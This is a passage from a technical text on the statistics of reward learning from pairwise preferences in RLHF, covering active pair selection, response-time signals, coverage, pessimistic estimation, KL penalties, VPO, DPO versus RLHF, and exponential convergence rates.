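Active selection of pairs helped less in Li and colleagues' experiments. They trained a reward head on 4,096 frozen features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 6,400 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. Maximum likelihood reached 69.5% accuracy with random pairs and 69.8% with uncertain ones, a difference smaller than the reported spread of about 0.5 points over five runs. For their one-pass estimator, choosing uncertain pairs raised accuracy from 69.0% to 70.4%. The benefit of active selection therefore seems to vary widely with the pool of pairs and the training method.

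Choosing pairs based on earlier labels leaves the likelihood unchanged, because each new label still follows the Bradley–Terry model given its pair. However, the pairs then depend on the noise in earlier labels, so confidence bounds derived for fixed pairs no longer apply directly.

For networks whose features change during training, the gradient of the reward gap can replace z. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, average the outer products of these gradients and look for new pairs that raise the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. This adds information in the direction that the data cover worst. Their bound on the parameter error shrinks to zero as n grows, unlike the nonlinear bound of Zhu and colleagues.

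The new bound holds only if the smallest eigenvalue at the true parameters is positive, the reward is smooth in its parameters, and the allowed parameter region is small enough. Each comparison adds a rank-one matrix, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever the network has more parameters than comparisons. The bound therefore does not apply to full fine-tuning of a language model. Even in the linear case, the bound still contains the factor κ, and the selection rule does not distinguish close comparisons from those with predictable outcomes.

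Their experiment used a reward network with 84 parameters for HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They trained it on 100 comparisons labelled by the simulator's own reward and then collected 50 more. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 77.4% with random collection and to 96.4% with their method. This large gain comes from one small task, and the reported figures include no measure of spread between runs. Finding the best batch exactly would mean checking every possible combination of candidates, so they recommend building the batch one candidate at a time.

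### Choosing closer opponents

Comparing a response with a randomly chosen one often wastes a label, because the result is easy to predict. Das and colleagues criticise an earlier method for picking one response carefully and the other at random, since a labeler will nearly always prefer the first. The same problem arises in online RLHF, where labelers compare new responses that the policy writes during training. If one response in every pair comes from the original model, the policy's response wins almost every time as the policy improves.

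Suppose two candidate responses have rewards of 8 and 9, and the original model's response has a reward of 2. The candidates beat the original response 99.75% and 99.91% of the time. Estimating the difference between the candidates by comparing each with the original response takes almost 600 times as many comparisons as comparing them directly, where the better one wins 73% of the time.

A team can also estimate a large reward gap by adding up smaller ones between intermediate responses. Measuring a gap of 10 directly with n comparisons gives a variance of about 22,000/n. If responses are available at every 2 units of reward, the team can split the same n comparisons among five neighbouring pairs and add the estimated gaps. The variance is then 238/n, about 90 times smaller. With steps of fixed size, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows like R² rather than e^R. This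 saving depends on the assumption that odds multiply along the chain.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm called SE-POPO. Training runs in about R stages. In each stage, the current policy generates one response and a fixed opponent policy generates the other. The policy learned in that stage becomes the opponent for the next.

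Even a weak opponent helps at the start, because a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best policy would must earn at least a constant amount more reward than the opponent. After enough stages, the opponent is strong and the gaps in reward are small. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, the reward it loses relative to the best response is at most 20R times the corresponding loss in win probability, with no factor exponential in R.

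SE-POPO provably finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the best using on the order of dR⁷/ε² samples, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the reward class. Earlier bounds for online RLHF grew exponentially with R. The new bound scales better, but it can still be large. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than e^R for every R from 2 to about 21. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while e^R is about 22,000.

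The theorem also assumes that the preference probability is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. With a linear reward, the probability is σ(θ·z), which is not linear in θ, so the d in this bound may be much larger than the number of reward features. Chen and colleagues use a general measure of complexity to extend the result to other classes.

SE-POPO keeps the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood and adds a bonus that encourages the policy to try responses that might beat the opponent. It needs no separate reward model because it uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which expresses the reward through the policy's log probabilities. The published experiments used a simplified bonus because the full one required generating new text at every update, which was too slow.

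In three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the practical gains were modest. The preference model that supplied the training labels also judged responses to held-out prompts, giving SE-POPO a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for iterative DPO and 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rates were 40.1% for SE-POPO, 36.1% for iterative DPO and 38.2% for XPO. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the opponents from that of the bonus.

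Another experiment with iterative DPO varied only the source of the second response. After two rounds, the win rate against the starting model was 87.0% when both responses came from the current policy and 86.8% when one came from the starting model. The average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. The win rates were nearly equal despite this clear difference in reward, for the same reason that comparisons against a weak opponent make poor training data. In the third round, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%.

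Once a model is in use, opponents also have to be good enough to show to users. Li and colleagues propose keeping only responses that could still be the best, given the uncertainty in the estimate, and then showing the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain. They bound the total reward lost on both responses over T rounds by a term of order d√(κT).

However, if every pair is evenly matched, so that θ·z is 0, the comparisons give no information about the length of θ, and so none about the overall scale of the rewards. For a single feature with weight θ, the information about that weight is z²p(1 − p). A larger feature difference increases z² but makes the result more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). The best pairs for estimating the weight have a reward gap of 2.4, where the favourite wins 92% of the time.

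### Response times and other signs of strength

A label could also carry more information if it recorded how strongly the person preferred one response. The annotator's response time could indicate this, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better, and annotation software can record it automatically.

The drift–diffusion model from psychology shows how much this might help. In this model, evidence accumulates as a random walk, and the person chooses A when it reaches +a or B when it reaches −a. The walk's drift v increases with the reward gap. The person chooses A with probability σ(2av), so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a gap of g = 2av.

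If the walk stops at X after time T, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on v is vX − v²T/2. Its derivative is X − vT, which is the accumulated noise and has a variance equal to the average decision time, (a/v)tanh(av). Converting from v to g, the information in the choice and the time together is

tanh(g/2)/(2g).

| Reward gap | Information in the choice alone | Information in the choice and the time |
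|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.121 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.050 |

Response time adds no information near an even match, but at a reward gap of 10 it multiplies the information from a comparison by about 1,100. With response time included, information falls roughly as 1/g as the gap g grows, instead of as e^(−g). These figures assume that the analyst knows the threshold and can observe the decision time on its own. When the comparison is between language model responses, the recorded time also includes reading both, which may take much longer than choosing between them.

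*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of the response times, and only within groups where times are comparable, such as one annotator's labels. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest preference and adds an artificial item with a score of 0 at the bottom. It then fits the ranking by the Plackett–Luce likelihood, with each comparison's reward gap as its score.

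For two comparisons with fitted gaps of 2 and 1 in favour of the preferred responses, this likelihood is 0.49 if the faster decision has the larger gap and 0.22 if the slower one does. The ordinary log loss is the same in both cases. When a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so a dataset can mix labels with and without a strength signal.

In simulations with known rewards and annotators who worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry baseline using 61% to 83% of the data. Each experiment was repeated 100 times. Shuffling the response times removed much of the benefit. A method that predicted the times directly from the reward gaps did worse than the baseline because it ignored the differences between annotators.

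Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons labelled by 227 crowdworkers. They trained each reward model 30 times, and ranking by response time performed poorly even after they grouped the data by annotator and text length. They suggest the times were hard to interpret because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge several categories and write justifications.

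Agreement between annotators was a better signal. Four people had labelled each MultiPref comparison, and ranking the comparisons by how well their annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points. This ranking matched the baseline's final score there with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

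Some of the improvement on MultiPref's test data may not come from preference strength. On that test, even random strength rankings beat the baseline trained for three epochs. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect of the ranking loss. The random rankings gave no benefit on RewardBench 2, so the gain from agreement there is better evidence that strength matters.

Measuring agreement also requires several labels per pair. The ordinary log loss can already use those labels if each vote is counted as a separate comparison. A 3-to-1 vote then pulls the reward gap towards log 3, or about 1.1, and a unanimous vote pushes it higher. The Bradley–Terry baseline in the experiment did not use preference strength, so the result does not show whether ranking by agreement is better than maximum likelihood on the individual votes.

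## Why an accurate reward estimate can still give a bad policy

The error bounds so far cover the reward gaps between responses that people compared. A policy can choose among all the responses the language model might write, and training steers it towards those with the highest fitted rewards. Some of these responses are good, but others have high fitted rewards because the fit overestimates them. A reward model can therefore be accurate on nearly every comparison in its dataset and still produce a bad policy.

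A policy's suboptimality is the gap between its expected true reward and that of the best policy. The simplest policy to study is the greedy one, which always picks the response with the highest fitted reward.

### Four responses and one unlucky label

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt, four responses and a linear reward. The true parameter is θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response, and its weight only makes the weights sum to zero. The first two features are (1, 1) for response 1, (1, 0) for response 2, (0, 0) for response 3 and (0, 1) for response 4. The true rewards are therefore −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so response 4 is best.

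Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, one is between responses 2 and 3, and none involves response 4.

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of θ₂. The reward gap between responses 4 and 3 is also θ₂, so the data show that response 4 is better than response 3 by about 0.1, even though response 4 never appears in the data.

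The only evidence about θ₁ is the single comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is worse by 1, but it still wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising with θ₁ until the estimate reaches the limit on the length of θ, which is 2 here. If n is 10,000 and the estimate of θ₂ is 0.1, the fitted θ₁ is 1.36, while the true value is −1. The greedy policy then picks response 1 and loses 1.0. (If the estimate of θ₂ happens to be negative, it picks response 2 and loses 1.1.)

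The published proof shows that the expected loss is at least 0.13 when n is above 500. It multiplies 0.26, a lower bound on the chance of the unlucky label, by a 50% chance that the other comparisons come out as expected. A more careful calculation gives about 0.26 for every n above 1. After the unlucky label, the estimate of θ₁ is positive unless response 1 beats response 2 so often that the length limit forces the estimate below zero, which has at most about a 2% chance of happening.

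The greedy policy makes its mistake even though responses 1 and 2 are the most frequently compared of the four. People compared them almost entirely with each other, so their estimated advantage over responses 3 and 4 depends on one label.

The estimator is as accurate as the error bound guarantees. With 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error in the compared gaps is typically about 0.03 even after the unlucky label, because an error of 2.36 in one comparison barely affects an average over 10,000. A different estimator would not help much. Ridge regularisation would shrink the estimate of θ₁, but the estimate would stay positive, so the greedy policy would make the same choice.

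More data doesn't help because the design compares the crucial pair, responses 2 and 3, only once, however large n is. If 100 of the 10,000 comparisons were between that pair, the chance that response 2 won at least half of them would be less than one in a million. The theorem shows that a large n alone cannot guarantee a good policy, not that greedy policies fail in general as datasets grow.

### Coverage

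Coverage describes how well the comparisons determine the rewards of the responses that a policy would choose. Because comparisons reveal only gaps, we need a baseline to measure those rewards from. Let v be the baseline's feature vector and m the average feature vector of the policy's responses. The coverage term is

c = √((m − v)ᵀ(V + λI)⁻¹(m − v)),

where V is again the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons and λ is a small positive number. A small c means good coverage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the policy's estimated advantage over the baseline is at most c times the weighted error of θ.

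With response 3 as the baseline, c is about 1 for response 4 and about √n for responses 1 and 2, so at n = 10,000 a weighted error of 0.03 can become an error of 3 in the estimated reward of response 1.

Choosing the greedy policy is safe when the data cover every candidate policy well. It is also safe when the poorly covered responses have fitted rewards too low to be chosen. It can fail only when a response is both poorly covered and overestimated, and maximizing the fitted reward makes choosing such a response more likely.

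### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

Pessimistic MLE keeps the estimator and changes how the policy uses it. Zhu and colleagues first fit θ by maximum likelihood. They then form a confidence set of all the parameters whose weighted distance from the estimate is at most

f = C√(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²),

the finite-sample error bound, so the set contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For each policy, they compute the lowest average advantage over the baseline that any parameter in the set allows. Ignoring the limit on the length of θ, this is

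(fitted advantage over the baseline) − f × c.

The method returns the policy that maximizes this number. The same worst-case θ applies to all prompts at once, so a policy can have good coverage on average even if its coverage on individual prompts is poor.

The table shows the calculation after the unlucky label, with n = 10,000 and response 3 as the baseline. It uses a radius of f = 0.05, which is reasonable given the large-sample errors.

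| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Coverage term c | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | 100 | −3.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | 100 | −3.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |

The pessimistic policy picks response 4 and loses nothing. However, the proven radius is much larger than 0.05. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 7, mostly because κ is 288. With that radius, the method would pick response 3, which loses only 0.1, and it would need about 50 million comparisons to switch to response 4.

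The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose that the true θ lies in the confidence set. Then the pessimistic value of the chosen policy is no higher than its true value. It is also at least as high as the pessimistic value of the best policy, because the method maximises this quantity. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy, which gives

suboptimality ≤ 2f × (coverage term of the best policy).

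The bound for pessimistic MLE no longer depends on how well the data cover the chosen policy. Greedy selection lacks this guarantee because its loss also depends on how much the fitted reward model overestimates the policy it selects. The same proof works with any other policy in place of the best one, so pessimistic MLE does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

Pessimism can do much worse than greedy selection when the best policy has poor coverage. If θ₁ is 1 instead of −1 and the third weight is −1.1, response 1 becomes the best, with a reward of 1.1. The greedy policy picks response 1 whenever response 2 wins its one comparison, which happens 73% of the time. With response 3 as the baseline and f = 0.05, the pessimistic policy still avoids response 1 because the data cover it poorly, and so loses about 1.0 every time.

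### How good the guarantee is

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. They consider all problems in which the coverage term of the best policy, with v = 0, is at most Λ. When d is above 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², every method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least a constant times

Λ√(d/n).

The construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. Most comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, and only a share 2/Λ² are between responses 1 and 3. On each prompt, response 1 is either better or worse than response 2 by a small amount Δ. Only about 6n/(dΛ²) labels per prompt involve response 1, so when Δ is around Λ√(d/n), no method can reliably tell whether response 1 is better or worse than response 2. Any method then chooses wrongly on a sizeable share of the prompts and loses Δ on each.

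The lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on Λ, d and n, but it does not include κ. The upper bound is proportional to κ, which grows exponentially with the reward range. The lower bound is derived from comparisons in which both options are almost equally likely to be preferred. "Minimax optimal" here means optimal when the reward range is treated as a constant.

### The baseline matters

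Without a baseline, the coverage term can be arbitrarily large because of uncertainty that doesn't affect which response is better. Suppose a prompt has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, which adds the same amount to both rewards. With v = 0, the coverage term of either response therefore grows without limit as λ shrinks. Setting v to the second response's features removes the shared feature, and c is then at most 1 for both responses.

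Subtracting the same vector v from every feature vector doesn't affect the greedy policy, but it can change the pessimistic one because the size of the penalty depends on v. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

This rule fails in their own four-response problem. Response 2 is the most common, appearing in all n comparisons. Relative to response 2, response 1 is well covered, while responses 3 and 4 have coverage terms of about √n. With n = 10,000 and f = 0.05, the pessimistic policy picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.0, even when the single label correctly favours response 3. The upper bound still holds, but it is too large to be informative because the best response is poorly covered relative to this baseline.

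Pessimistic MLE searches for a policy that is better than the baseline with high confidence. If the baseline is bad and few comparisons connect it to anything better, the selected policy stays close to the baseline.

### The penalty that practitioners use

Exact pessimism needs a confidence set, and nobody has a practical way to compute a trustworthy one for a large neural network. The usual RLHF objective instead subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting policy. Zhu and colleagues argue that their theory gives a reason for this penalty, because the penalty keeps the policy within the part of the response space that the data cover.

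The argument can be made exact under some assumptions. Suppose both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the starting policy, there are many comparisons, and v is the starting policy's average feature vector. Let w be the new policy's probability of a response divided by the starting policy's. Then

c ≤ √(½ × average of (w − 1)² over the starting policy's responses).

A policy that stays close in this sense has good coverage. But the KL divergence averages log w over the new policy's responses, and log w grows far more slowly than (w − 1)². If the new policy gives 1% of its probability to a kind of response that the starting policy produces once in a billion responses, the KL divergence is only 0.15, but the bound on c is 224.

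The KL penalty also does not depend on how much evidence supports each fitted reward. In the four-response problem, a starting policy that picks each response a quarter of the time has an average loss of 0.55. After the unlucky label, optimising with β = 1 moves probability towards responses 1 and 2 and raises the average loss to 0.84. A larger β makes this increase smaller, but the new policy is worse than the starting one at every finite β. Pessimistic MLE avoids the mistake because its penalty on responses 1 and 2 is a hundred times its penalty on response 4.

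Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) write in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* that pessimism reduces the problem of poor coverage, but that the problem remains in RLHF with a KL penalty. Their bounds for this setting include coverage coefficients.

The two penalties also differ in that the pessimistic radius f shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows, whereas β stays fixed unless the developer lowers it. A fixed β keeps the policy near the starting policy, which lowers its reward somewhat even when the fitted reward is exact.

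### Over-optimisation

Zhu and colleagues connect their theorem to a 2022 experimental finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. The true reward of a policy first rose and then fell as the policy was trained against a learned reward model. Researchers call this pattern reward over-optimisation.

Overestimating the reward of a single response is enough to produce a bad policy. Suppose the starting policy chooses about equally between two responses with rewards of 0 and 1, both fitted correctly. Once in 10,000 times, it gives a third response, which has a true reward of −2 and a fitted reward of 2. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the starting policy, toward this third response.

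| Penalty strength β | Probability of the third response | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the starting policy | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.81 | −1.45 |

At first, the policy raises the fitted reward by shifting probability from the first response to the second, which the data support. Once that gain is nearly used up, the policy can raise the fitted reward further only by shifting probability to the third response.

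The theorem describes the end of this process, comparing a fully greedy policy with the best one. It doesn't predict the initial rise in true reward, or how far a policy can be optimised against a given reward model before true reward falls. It also assumes that the true reward is linear in known features. In practice, there may be no parameter setting that fits people's preferences, so the reward model may be wrong even about well-covered responses. Pessimism about sampling error does not correct this, and an experiment that shows true reward falling does not identify whether sampling error or the model's inability to fit the preferences caused the fall.

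### Building pessimism into the likelihood

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid computing a confidence set. Their method, VPO, adds a penalty to the log loss when it fits the reward:

log loss of the reward + α × (highest value that any policy could achieve under it).

"Value" here means average reward minus β times the KL divergence. If two reward functions fit the labels about equally well, VPO selects the one with the lower achievable value. An optimistic reward for a poorly covered response has little support in the labels, so a small penalty is enough to remove it.

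Adding a constant to every reward changes the value of a reward function but not the log loss. VPO therefore fixes the zero point by requiring the average reward to be zero under a chosen calibration policy. This constraint serves the same purpose as the baseline v.

Finding the best policy for every candidate reward would be expensive, but a formula avoids the search. The policy with the highest value gives each response a probability p proportional to p₀e^(r/β), where p₀ is its probability under the starting policy. Taking logs, r equals β log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the calibrated reward averages zero, the best achievable value is

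−β × (average of log(p/p₀) over the calibration policy's responses).

VPO can therefore train the policy directly. It minimises the log loss, with β log(p/p₀) in place of the reward, plus a term that raises the log probability of the calibration responses. If these are the preferred responses in the dataset, the extra term is ordinary supervised training on them.

Mei and colleagues prove that the VPO policy is pessimistic. It maximises its value under the least favourable reward function, which is chosen with a penalty for fitting the labels badly. This is equivalent to using a confidence set based on the log loss, with a radius that depends on α and the policy.

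In the four-response problem, suppose the label is the unlucky one, with n = 10,000, α = √n = 100 and β close to zero. With response 3 as the zero point, VPO gives response 4 a probability of about 99.5% and loses 0.005. If the calibration policy instead matches the distribution of preferred responses in the data, it puts almost all its probability on responses 1 and 2. VPO then loses about 1.0 whichever response the single label favors, as does exact pessimism with response 2 as its baseline.

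The theorem for VPO with a fixed dataset bounds the loss at order 1/√n when the data have sufficient coverage. Unlike the bound for pessimistic MLE, this bound also depends on how well the data cover the learned policy relative to the calibration policy. Both bounds grow exponentially with the limit on the length of θ.

On a simulated problem with ten responses, VPO had lower suboptimality than a plain maximum-likelihood baseline, averaged over 50 runs. Mei and colleagues also trained three language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, pairing each correct answer with the three wrong ones. In the February 2025 revision of the paper, they report that VPO performed consistently well on all three models and avoided over-optimisation. The labels in this test came from an answer key and covered every option, so the test provides little evidence about how VPO handles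 responses that nobody compared.

When a team can collect new labels during training, VPO reverses the sign of the penalty. It then favours higher reward estimates, so the policy tries uncertain responses and labelers can correct the overestimates. In their 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues present this version and note that, if the calibration policy stays fixed, the bound on the total loss contains a factor of e^(2r + r/β), where r limits the length of θ. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 160,000. A refinement from 2025 uses the current policy for calibration and draws the two responses from consecutive policies. For a finite set of separate responses, this removes the exponential dependence on r/β, although the total loss over T rounds grows slightly faster than √T, as T^((β + 1)/(β + 2)).

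### Fitting the policy directly

When α = 0, VPO reduces to direct preference optimisation (DPO). The term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the reward gap, so DPO can fit the policy's parameters by maximum likelihood without a separate reward model.

If the policy class contains exactly the optimal policies for the reward class, DPO gives the same result as fitting a reward and then optimizing a policy against it on the same data, so it has the same coverage problem. In the four-response problem with a uniform starting policy and β = 1, DPO also loses 0.84 after the unlucky label.

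The methods differ when the two classes differ. Nika and colleagues compare linear rewards with d_R features and policies whose log probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. If both classes contain the truth, they bound the suboptimality, up to constants and logarithms, by

- β × D + √(d_R/n) for RLHF
- β × D + d_P/(βn) for DPO

where D is the KL divergence between the best policy and the starting policy. Setting β to about √(d_P/n) makes the DPO bound of order √(d_P/n). The comparison then depends mainly on which class has more parameters. With 100 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 10,000 comparisons, the two rates are 0.10 and 0.32 before constants.

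At a fixed β, the second term falls like 1/n for DPO and like 1/√n for RLHF. The faster rate doesn't make DPO more efficient, because both methods return the same policy when the two classes match, so any difference between the bounds must come from the proofs. These rates also leave out the coverage coefficients in the bounds, which depend on the direction in feature space that the data cover worst. In the four-response problem, these coefficients grow like √n.

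Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that is not linear in the features. RLHF then has an extra error that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra term is β times the KL divergence between the best policy in its class and the ideal policy, and they argue that lowering β can control it. This works only if the divergence doesn't grow as β falls. If the policy class always leaves a 10% probability on a response whose true reward is lower by 1, the divergence grows like 0.1/β, and the extra term approaches 0.1 instead of zero.

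Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, remove sampling error by assuming unlimited comparisons between responses drawn from the starting policy. They also assume exact optimisation, then ask which method gives the higher value under the true reward, including the KL penalty.

| Reward class | Policy class | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
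| Contains the true reward | Contains the optimal policy | Both methods find the optimal policy |
| Contains the true reward | Too limited | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO can do worse |
| Too limited | Contains the optimal policy | DPO finds the optimal policy, and RLHF can do worse |
| Too limited | Too limited | Equal if the classes match, otherwise either can win |

In the second case, DPO can do worse than RLHF because it trains the policy to predict labels on pairs sampled from the starting policy. When the policy class is limited, the policy that predicts those labels best may not have the highest value. RLHF instead first recovers the true reward and then maximises value directly. Collecting new comparisons during training (online DPO) may not close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to make the DPO loss approximate the policy's value. In the last case,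 where the reward and policy classes match, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO.

Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, whose reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, as an example of unequal capacity. DPO has the advantage when data is unlimited and the reward model is too small. With limited data, the bounds of Nika and colleagues favour the smaller reward model if it can still represent the true reward. A team therefore can't choose between the methods from parameter counts alone.

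Limited data can also favour RLHF when the reward is sparse. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which only k of the d reward features matter. DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model limited to k nonzero weights achieves about k log(d)/n. With 4,000 features, 20 of them relevant, and 80,000 comparisons, these rates are 0.05 and 0.002 before constants. But finding the best k features exactly can require searching a huge number of subsets. A more practical method, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, has an error bound of order √(k log(d)/n), or about 0.046 here. Ordinary maximum likelihood does not exploit sparsity, so a reward model fitted that way to all 4,000 features would also have an error of order d/n.

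## When error falls faster than one over the square root of the sample size

The lower bound of order √(d/n) on suboptimality describes the hardest problem at each sample size, and that problem changes as n grows. Its construction shrinks the gap between the best response and its rival like 1/√n, so even a large sample isn't enough to identify the better one reliably. In a fixed problem the gap is constant, so the better response can be identified with enough labels. The bound also measures loss in plain reward and assumes noisy labels. With a different objective, or with labels that are never wrong, error can fall like 1/n.

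### A fixed problem with a clear best response

Suppose people compare two responses n times and the policy picks the one with more wins, as greedy selection from the MLE does. The table shows the expected loss for a fixed gap of 0.15 and for the gap that makes the loss largest at each n.

| Comparisons (n) | Standard error of the fitted gap | Expected loss, gap fixed at 0.15 | Expected loss, worst gap for that n |
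|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.0013 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | below 10⁻¹³ | 0.0034 |

The error in the estimated gap shrinks only as 1/√n. At a fixed gap, the policy improves much faster because it depends only on the gap's sign, and the chance of getting the sign wrong falls exponentially with n. The margin condition for neural rewards is a milder assumption than a fixed gap, since it limits how common near-ties are without ruling them out.

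Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that loss can fall exponentially in the number of comparisons n when rewards are linear. They assume finitely many prompts and responses, a unique best response to each prompt, and a known bound on the absolute value of rewards. They also assume that each compared pair keeps a fixed share of the n comparisons as n grows. Finally, the feature difference between any two responses to a prompt must be a linear combination of the feature differences of the compared pairs. Otherwise, two parameter vectors can give the same label probabilities but different best responses, so no method's loss can go to zero for both.

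Their algorithm, RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights), works as follows:

1. For each compared pair, compute the share of comparisons that the first response won.
2. Clip that share to between 1/(1 + e^(2L)) and e^(2L)/(1 + e^(2L)), because no reward gap can exceed 2L.
3. Convert the clipped share into log-odds, which estimate the pair's reward gap.
4. To estimate the gap of any other pair, write its feature difference as a weighted sum of the compared ones and apply the same weights to the log-odds.
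5. For each prompt, pick the response whose estimated gap over every other response is at least zero.

Usually, many sets of weights w work in step 4. RL-LOW uses the set that minimises Σ w²/N, a proxy for the variance of the estimate.

For example, suppose three responses each have their own feature, and 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and 10% between A and C. Estimating the gap between A and C from their direct comparisons alone gives Σ w²/N = 10, and adding the two gaps through B gives 4.4. The best combination puts a weight of 4/13 on the direct estimate and 9/13 on the estimate through B, which reduces the sum to 3.1.

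Although the weights differ for every pair, Chen and Tan's formula for them shows that a single parameter vector produces all the estimated gaps:

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ N z × (clipped log-odds),

where V = Σ Nzzᵀ. This is ordinary least squares, with the log-odds as the outcome and each pair weighted by its number of labels. It also explains why step 5 always finds a response, since gaps computed from one θ̂ cannot form a cycle.

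The computation requires no iterative fitting and takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations, plus SAd to score A responses to each of S prompts. With n = 80,000 comparisons and d = 4,000 features, the first two terms come to about 1.3 trillion operations, ignoring constant factors.

### The hardness of a problem

Let Δ be the amount by which a response trails the best response to the same prompt, and let γ be the minimised value of Σ w²/N for the gap between them. The hardness of the problem is

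H = the largest value of γ/Δ² over all suboptimal responses.

By the same formula, γ equals zᵀV⁻¹z, the square of the coverage term for that response with the best response as the baseline. A problem is hard if another response is close in reward to the best one or poorly connected to it by the data. In the example with three responses, suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0. Then γ/Δ² is 7.5 for B and 3.1 for C. B determines the hardness, despite its better coverage, because its reward is closer to A's.

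Chen and Tan prove that, once n is large enough, the expected loss of RL-LOW is at most

e^(−n/(C_up H)),

where C_up depends only on L. They also prove a lower bound for problems in which one rival is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other. For each of these problems there is a second one, with the same comparisons but a different θ and a hardness between H and 8H. No algorithm can make the sum of its expected losses on the two problems smaller than e^(−n/(C_lo H)) when n is large.

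In the second problem, the hardest rival is Δ above the first problem's best response instead of Δ below it. The proof uses the parameter change that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change in the compared gaps, which is (2Δ)²/γ = 4/H. For the Bradley–Terry model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of labels is at most n/8 times this, or n/(2H). An algorithm that almost always succeeds on one problem must therefore fail on the other with probability at least about e^(−n/(2H)).

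The upper and lower bounds depend on n and H in the same way, which establishes that H is the right measure of difficulty. But their constants differ so much that the bounds don't give a usable estimate of how many comparisons a team needs. For L = 1, the constant C_up in the proof is about 9 million, so the exponent in the upper bound is more than 4 million times smaller than the n/(2H) in the lower bound.

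H is also a poor guide when near-ties are common. If one prompt has a second-best response that trails by 0.001, H is at least a million times the γ for that response, even though confusing the two loses only 0.001 in reward. Open-ended text has many near-ties, so error may not start to fall exponentially at realistic sample sizes. The bound of order 1/√n is then more informative, because it doesn't penalise mistakes that barely lower the reward.

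### Whether maximum likelihood is slower

Chen and Tan explain why they designed a new algorithm instead of extending pessimistic MLE, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward in a confidence set. The guarantee for pessimistic MLE fails with probability δ, which the analyst chooses in advance. Proving an expected loss of e^(−n/H) would require setting δ to about e^(−n/H), which the analyst cannot do because H depends on the unknown θ.

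This obstacle concerns how to tune the confidence set, and pessimistic MLE can still achieve fast rates. Setting δ = e^(−√n) requires no knowledge of H, and the confidence set still shrinks as n grows. In a fixed, well-covered problem, once n is large enough, the method is guaranteed to pick the best responses except with probability at most e^(−√n), which falls faster than any power of 1/n.

Plain MLE has no δ to choose, and Chen and Tan do not analyse it. The finite-sample lemma of Zhu and colleagues already gives it an exponential rate. Greedy selection makes a mistake only if the fitted gap between some response and the best one is wrong by at least Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted error of θ must then be at least Δ/√γ, and so at least 1/√H. The lemma holds for every δ with the same estimate, so we can choose the δ at which its bound equals 1/√H. This gives

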